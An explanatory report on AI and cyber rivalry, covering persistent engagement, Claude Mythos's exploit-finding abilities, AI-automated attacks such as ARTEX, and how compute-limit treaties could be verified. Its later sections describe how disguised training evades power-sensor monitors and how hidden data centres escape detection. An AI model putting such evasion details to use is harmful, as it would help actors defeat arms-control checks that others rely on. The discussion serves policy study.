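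In 2018 the United States adopted a strategy that its Cyber Command calls persistent engagement. American hackers would work continuously inside foreign networks to disrupt operations early, instead of waiting for attacks and threatening to punish them. The White House made these missions easier to approve. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who developed much of the theory, argue that deterrence suits weapons that nobody wants to use. Hacking, they argue, happens between rivals every day, and a state that holds back loses a little each time without ever suffering an attack serious enough to justify war. They expect constant contact to teach both sides where the unwritten limits are.

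During the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of a Russian company that ran propaganda accounts, as *The Washington Post* later reported. American teams have also gone to dozens of friendly countries, at their invitation, to look for foreign hackers. They often publish the malicious software they find, which makes it much less useful to the hackers because security companies can then recognise it.

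The Columbia University scholar Jason Healey accepted in 2019 that persistent engagement might work, but warned that a rival could see American "defence" inside its networks as aggression and respond with more attacks. Max Smeets warned that foreign hackers often operate through computers in allied countries, and that those allies may not want Americans in their networks. Since then, Cyber Command has caused no known war, but Russian spies broke into at least nine American federal agencies through SolarWinds software in 2020, and the government learned of it from FireEye, a private security company. Nobody can count the attacks that persistent engagement prevented, so both its supporters and its critics can explain almost any result.

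In *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races* (2016), Anthony Craig and Brandon Valeriano looked for cyber arms races between two pairs of rivals, the United States and Iran, and North and South Korea. They checked for unusually rapid growth in indicators such as budgets and military cyber units, and found signs of an arms race in both pairs. The timing is consistent with Iran responding to Stuxnet. But two pairs are a small sample, and published budgets leave out most secret spending. Those budgets also combine defence with attack, so a country that spends more on protecting its hospitals from criminals could appear to be racing.

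Valeriano also found less fighting than talk of a race would suggest. He and Benjamin Jensen wrote in 2019 that rival states had carried out 272 documented cyber operations against each other from 2000 to 2016, that most were fairly minor, and that they rarely led to escalation. This is somewhat reassuring about AI rivalry, but the count leaves out undiscovered operations, and those years came before AI could do much of the hacking.

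### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One of the flaws it found had been in the video library FFmpeg for 16 years, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but, under the name Project Glasswing, gave it to a group of companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft for defensive work. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and added about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

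The NSA had kept its Windows flaw secret to spy. Anthropic's partners were supposed to get flaws fixed, and by late May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the hard part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. WannaCry shows why that work matters, because its victims had not installed a fix that had been available for 59 days.

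Chinese writers mostly took Anthropic's claims seriously. One publication for start-up founders joked that Anthropic could now collect "protection money" from companies that wanted their software checked. ChinaTalk translated a more serious complaint from analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same open-source software as everyone else, but Chinese security firms had no access to Mythos and would have to find the flaws themselves. IDC expected the gap between the two countries to widen. That fear was reasonable, though Chinese users can also install fixes for open-source software once they are published, so they would be most at risk in the weeks before then.

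Officials in Beijing were also worried. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

Both governments looked for ways to control who could use such models. Washington put export controls on the next version, Mythos 5. Anthropic made the model unavailable for a time, then restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Chinese regulators were considering limits in July on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

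### How long others took to catch up

At the launch, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* repeated reports that OpenAI was about six months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month and found it roughly level with Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos remained ahead on longer attacks. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos completed a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three.

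In June security researchers said that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding. AISI's wider tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put it four to seven months behind the best American models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), found that the gap had broadly held.

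| Ability first shown by | Roughly matched by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, April 2026** (short expert tasks) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Weeks |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026** (short tasks) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| **Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025** (simulated networks) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| **Claude Mythos 5, June 2026** (simulated networks) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4 months |

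Mythos 5 was better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so by this measure a Chinese company had caught up with the April model in about six months, the fast end of the 6 to 18 months Anthropic had predicted. A month later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so whatever limits Beijing had been considering didn't stop its release.

By then the Americans had better models. On 1 December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could solve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that nobody had planted a flaw in that network for the models to find. A country can therefore stay ahead for years while keeping each new ability to itself for only a few months. Those months may be enough for a defender that uses them to repair its systems. An attacker would have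 to strike before its rivals caught up or repaired the flaws it was relying on.

The table also understates what a weaker model can do. In July's joint British and American test, NIST reported that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed the 32-step break-in once in ten attempts, while the best American model managed seven. If one in ten is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 12 times would succeed with probability

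1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72,

about the same as one attempt with the best American model. Repetition can be cheap. AISI calculated that a full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model, at advertised prices. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened when an attack set off an alarm. On a well-guarded network, the first failure might give the attacker away.

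### Attack and defence in late 2026

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders. An attack either works or fails, so an AI system can tell whether it has succeeded and try again if it hasn't. Defenders often can't tell whether a change has made them safer, and a mistake can shut down the network they are protecting. People therefore have to approve each step, as Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon says nobody has yet worked out how to let defensive AI act safely on its own.

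When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, software makers were fixing flaws at a record rate, but officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the Linux project alone had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month. Three weeks after the launch, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements can both be true, because many of the new attacks used forgotten keys and unprotected systems, which a software update wouldn't have fixed.

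Most of the attention went to ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to run each stage of a break-in. Like EternalBlue, it spread beyond its makers, but nobody had to steal it. Software of this kind is meant to help organisations test their own security, but the FBI found criminals and state-sponsored groups using it. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, the FBI called ARTEX one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. By that week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" such attacks, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

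These attackers didn't need a secret or a frontier model. The NCSC said they used cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access. It said none of the weaknesses were new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

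States may be doing more with better models without getting caught. The clearest public case of state hacking with AI is from 2025, when Anthropic found Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its Claude Code software against about 30 organisations. Just Security notes that only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The hackers used an American company's product, so in this case the United States' lead in AI helped China to attack.

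## Can limits on AI be verified?

A government will accept limits on its own AI only if it can tell whether its rival is keeping to them. The difficulty of checking depends on the rule. If a treaty banned training any model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, inspectors would have to find out where the world's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is hiding more.

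*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing such a treaty. Four set an absolute limit on training, from 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft to 10²⁷. The limit chosen determines how large a secret data centre must be to break it. The table shows how long hidden H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, would take to reach three possible limits.

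| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| **1,000** | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| **10,000** | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| **100,000** | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A high limit is much easier to police, because only a very large secret site could break it in a reasonable time. But it also allows much more powerful models.

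### The available checks

Most of the ideas for checking such a rule appear in two long reports: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). The development times below are Scher and Thiergart's and are counted from when serious work begins.

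| Check | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry and inspections** | Declared chips are where their owners say | Locations and sizes of data centres | Under 1 year for a registry |
| **Location signals from chips** | Roughly where a chip is | Little else | 2 to 4 years |
| **Re-running declared work** | The chips did the work their owner reported | Code and models, unless a trusted site protects them | Needs research and trusted sites |
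| **Limits on connections between chips** | The chips can't easily join a large training run | Network layout | Possible soon with existing equipment |
| **Secure devices beside chips** | What a chip is doing | Potentially everything on the chip | 1 to 2 years, plus about a year to make and fit |
| **Security built into new chips** | What a chip is doing | Potentially everything on the chip | 3 to 5 years |
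| **Power sensors** | Whether training is under way | Patterns of activity | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| **Satellites** | Large data centres | Little that a rival can't already see | Ready |
| **Whistleblowers, interviews and spies** | Any violation that people know about | Any other secret those people know | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of their verification mechanisms need years of research. This is more convincing because MIRI wants a treaty and would gain from making verification look easy. Scher and Thiergart also say that governments could often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in.

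### Counting the chips

In the simplest system, each country would declare its data centres and register every AI chip in them. Inspectors would count a random sample, check the chips' identifying numbers, and install cameras to keep anyone from removing chips between visits.

New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, though they would also need access to China's own factories.

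Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Someone evading the limits would need only a hundredth of that number to perform more than 10²⁵ operations in a month.

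Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send each chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect their keys from a determined government.

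### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a data centre, its owner has to show that the data centre isn't breaking the limit. The owner could keep a record of every job and save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of training at random and repeat them in a data centre that both countries trusted. If the results matched the saved copies, the chips had done the work in the record.

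That would confirm the reported jobs, but inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. If a site has 10,000 H100s and its records explain 95 per cent of their working time, the remaining 5 per cent equals 500 chips running continuously. Those could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 19 months. A country with many such sites could reach that total much sooner by combining the unexplained time from each.

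Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about a method that doesn't require access to code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers a user's question sends out only a little text. One group working alone would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. But the slow connections would also hinder legitimate work with images and video, and researchers may find ways to train models with much less communication.

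Security features inside the chips could eventually make verification more precise. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could log what the chip does. Confidential computing lets an inspector run a test on a model without seeing the model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute used some of these in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues think existing versions are probably vulnerable to hacking.

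A government would also have to trust whoever made the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed making exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A secure processor fitted beside the chip might cause less suspicion, because both countries could examine its design, which would be much simpler than an AI chip's.

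### Tests with power sensors

In 2026 researchers tested whether an inspector could tell what a chip was doing from the electricity it used. During training, a chip repeatedly processes some data and then updates the model. A chip that is only using a model to answer questions doesn't make these updates, so its power use follows a different pattern.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector trained only on the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of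 the time. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

A detector built from examples of cheating may miss new kinds of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. In a test on one chip, this method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

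The method depends on an accurate recording of permitted activity. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out, constant false alarms made the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly ran training while the inspectors were recording, the detector could miss later training with no sign of a fault. Inspectors could check for this by running some training themselves to see if the alarm went off, but in Kimpson's tests that did not expose every corrupted recording.

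Putting a sensor on every chip would be a huge job, so metering a whole building's power would be more practical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated such a meter, which detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. Inspectors who responded to every alarm would face about three false ones a day at each site, so the paper also tested combining readings over a whole day. The best disguise it found hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a day the meter still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute for the same result.

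Checking a limit on operations requires knowing how much computing took place. A power meter is a poor guide to this because the energy used by each operation varies with the data and the type of arithmetic. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate that, in the worst case, power readings alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 because some types of arithmetic run faster than the declared type.) Extra checks, such as re-running the declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9 per cent. If that percentage held for a site with 10,000 H100s, hidden work could still reach 10²⁵ operations in about 200 days.

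These results are promising for methods that hardly existed two years ago. But the detection tests used a single chip or a simulation, and nobody tested the methods against a government with billions of dollars to spend on cheating.

### Finding hidden data centres

Sensors only help at data centres that inspectors know about. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software examined satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

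Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but only a month to exceed one of 10²⁵. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Even so, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for buildings.

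Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal what satellites miss. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He also suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. An American programme for reporting financial crimes pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

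Informants are easier to reward in a country with independent courts than in one where their families may disappear. The huge Soviet biological weapons programme, for instance, stayed largely hidden until one of its scientists defected. International inspectors may also lack the political support to follow up a tip. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

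### Combining imperfect checks

No single check is reliable enough, but several together could be. Suppose three checks catch 30, 40 and 50 per cent of violations, and whether one succeeds has no effect on the others. The chance that all three miss a violation is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21,

so together they catch 79 per cent.

Real checks are not independent. If all three tend to catch the same careless cheats, together they might catch little more than the 50 per cent that the best one catches alone. A cheat can lower the chance of detection further by choosing where to cheat. Suppose the 50 per cent check is a power meter, the 40 per cent check is re-running declared work, and the 30 per cent check is spying on secret sites. A government that trains its model at a secret site avoids the first two and faces only a 30 per cent chance of discovery. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system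 by its weakest part. They want several checks on declared work and several more on hidden sites, so that a cheat can't escape most of them by moving.

How much detection is enough depends on what a government could gain. Let *G* be its gain from cheating successfully, *L* its loss if caught, and *d* the chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*dL* ≥ (1 − *d*)*G*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*).

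If the gain is three times the loss, inspectors need to catch 75 per cent of violations, so 79 per cent is enough and 30 per cent is far too low. If the gain is 20 times the loss, they need to catch 95 per cent. Inspections, like the threat of sabotage under MAIM, therefore deter least when a leader expects the winner to take everything.

### When inspection is itself a threat

Inspectors could detect more if governments let them go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that governments usually refuse because inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn other things, such as how well a base is defended. For an agreement to work, inspectors must see enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting what they had learned than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

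In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, this conflict prevents agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always make a deal, however much either might gain by breaking it.

Their historical cases show that verification depends heavily on what is being limited. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, because shipyards took years to build one and spies could easily see it. They didn't limit military aircraft, because a factory making civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that guarded him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United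 States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of weapons that he no longer had.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the three settings they study account for nearly 40 per cent of all the world's arming over two centuries. That is a large share, but so few settings can't show how often states fail to agree for other reasons, such as domestic politics.

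AI looks like a hard case on their theory. Inspectors would need to see a lot, because forbidden training runs on the same chips as ordinary commercial work. The same data centre may hold model weights, customers' private data and military work, and an inspector who can examine a model may be able to copy it. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that American inspectors were looking for targets to sabotage, especially if Washington had adopted MAIM.

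Better technology could ease the conflict by letting inspectors check compliance while learning less about everything else. A power meter outside a building reveals much less than a review of the code running inside, and a sealed computer could test a model and report only whether it had passed. Another option, which Coe and Vaynman suggest, is for a neutral third party to inspect both sides and report only whether each is complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and spies would have a strong incentive to target it.

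### Can anyone count AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the whole approach rests on a "category error". Arms control counts weapons and caps their number, but AI is a general capability. The same model can help a lawyer, write fraudulent emails and design proteins on a single day, and an inspector would find nothing different in the data centre. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

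They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. They see China's proposals for international rules as an attempt to slow the country in front. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people, without seeking its consent.

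One reply is that inspectors can count chips even if they can't measure capabilities. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan depends on this, since controlling chips that have already left the factory requires knowing where they are. They also give examples of how poorly governments track chips now. In one, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips.

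They could fairly answer that an export control is useful even when some chips get through, because every chip it blocks is one that China doesn't have. If China secretly broke a treaty, the United States could end up worse off, since it would be holding back while China continued. A treaty therefore needs much better tracking than export controls do, and today's tracking isn't good enough even for those. This is a reason to improve tracking before signing a treaty, but it doesn't prove that a treaty can never work.

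Their prediction that China would cheat on anything important is harder to test. They base it on German violations after the First World War and Soviet ones during the Cold War. A War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of cases finds that rivals have reached arms control agreements in both tense and calm periods, and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

### When less compute is enough

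Even a perfectly enforced limit on compute would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would need one-eighth as many in two years. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could then train it in about five weeks instead of ten months.

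A treaty could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. It could also restrict research, as MIRI's draft would. Scher cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

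Scher lists 28 measures that might help enforce limits on research, including resident auditors at AI companies, software that checks their code for forbidden work, and reviews of papers before publication. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would read researchers' work and perhaps monitor their computers. If AI systems take over most of the research, governments will have fewer legal and moral worries about monitoring it, but anyone can copy those systems and run them somewhere else.

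Countries also need enough time to respond after they detect cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either country could advance by secretly restarting. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with its rival if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it restarted after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

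If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start. Gan's numbers are only illustrative, but the mechanism is a good reason to limit new chips as well as training. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest slowing chip production if governments need more time. They don't think a limit on any particular capability could last forever, and would use the delay to build defences before that capability spread.

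### Checking limits on military use

A limit on training doesn't stop an army from using the models it already has. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty governments face in restricting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Baker and colleagues suggest a treaty might restrict frontier models trained on weapons data. They concede that an army may need only a small model for a narrow task, and a model that steers a drone towards a truck could fall far below any compute limit worth enforcing.

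A promise to require human approval for attacks is even harder to check. A drone that waits for an operator's permission can look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. Inspectors would have to read that software, and would probably also learn from it how to jam or deceive the drone. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, since the evidence that would reassure a rival would also help it win a war. An army could also install different software after the inspectors left.

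Armies could keep tamper-proof records of who approved each strike, but they would be unlikely to give them to an enemy during the fighting. Investigators might learn something from captured weapons, though only after an army had used them. Whatever Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement, neither can currently check that the other is complying. The promise could still matter inside each country, because an officer who objected to an automatic attack could point out that the president had ruled it out.
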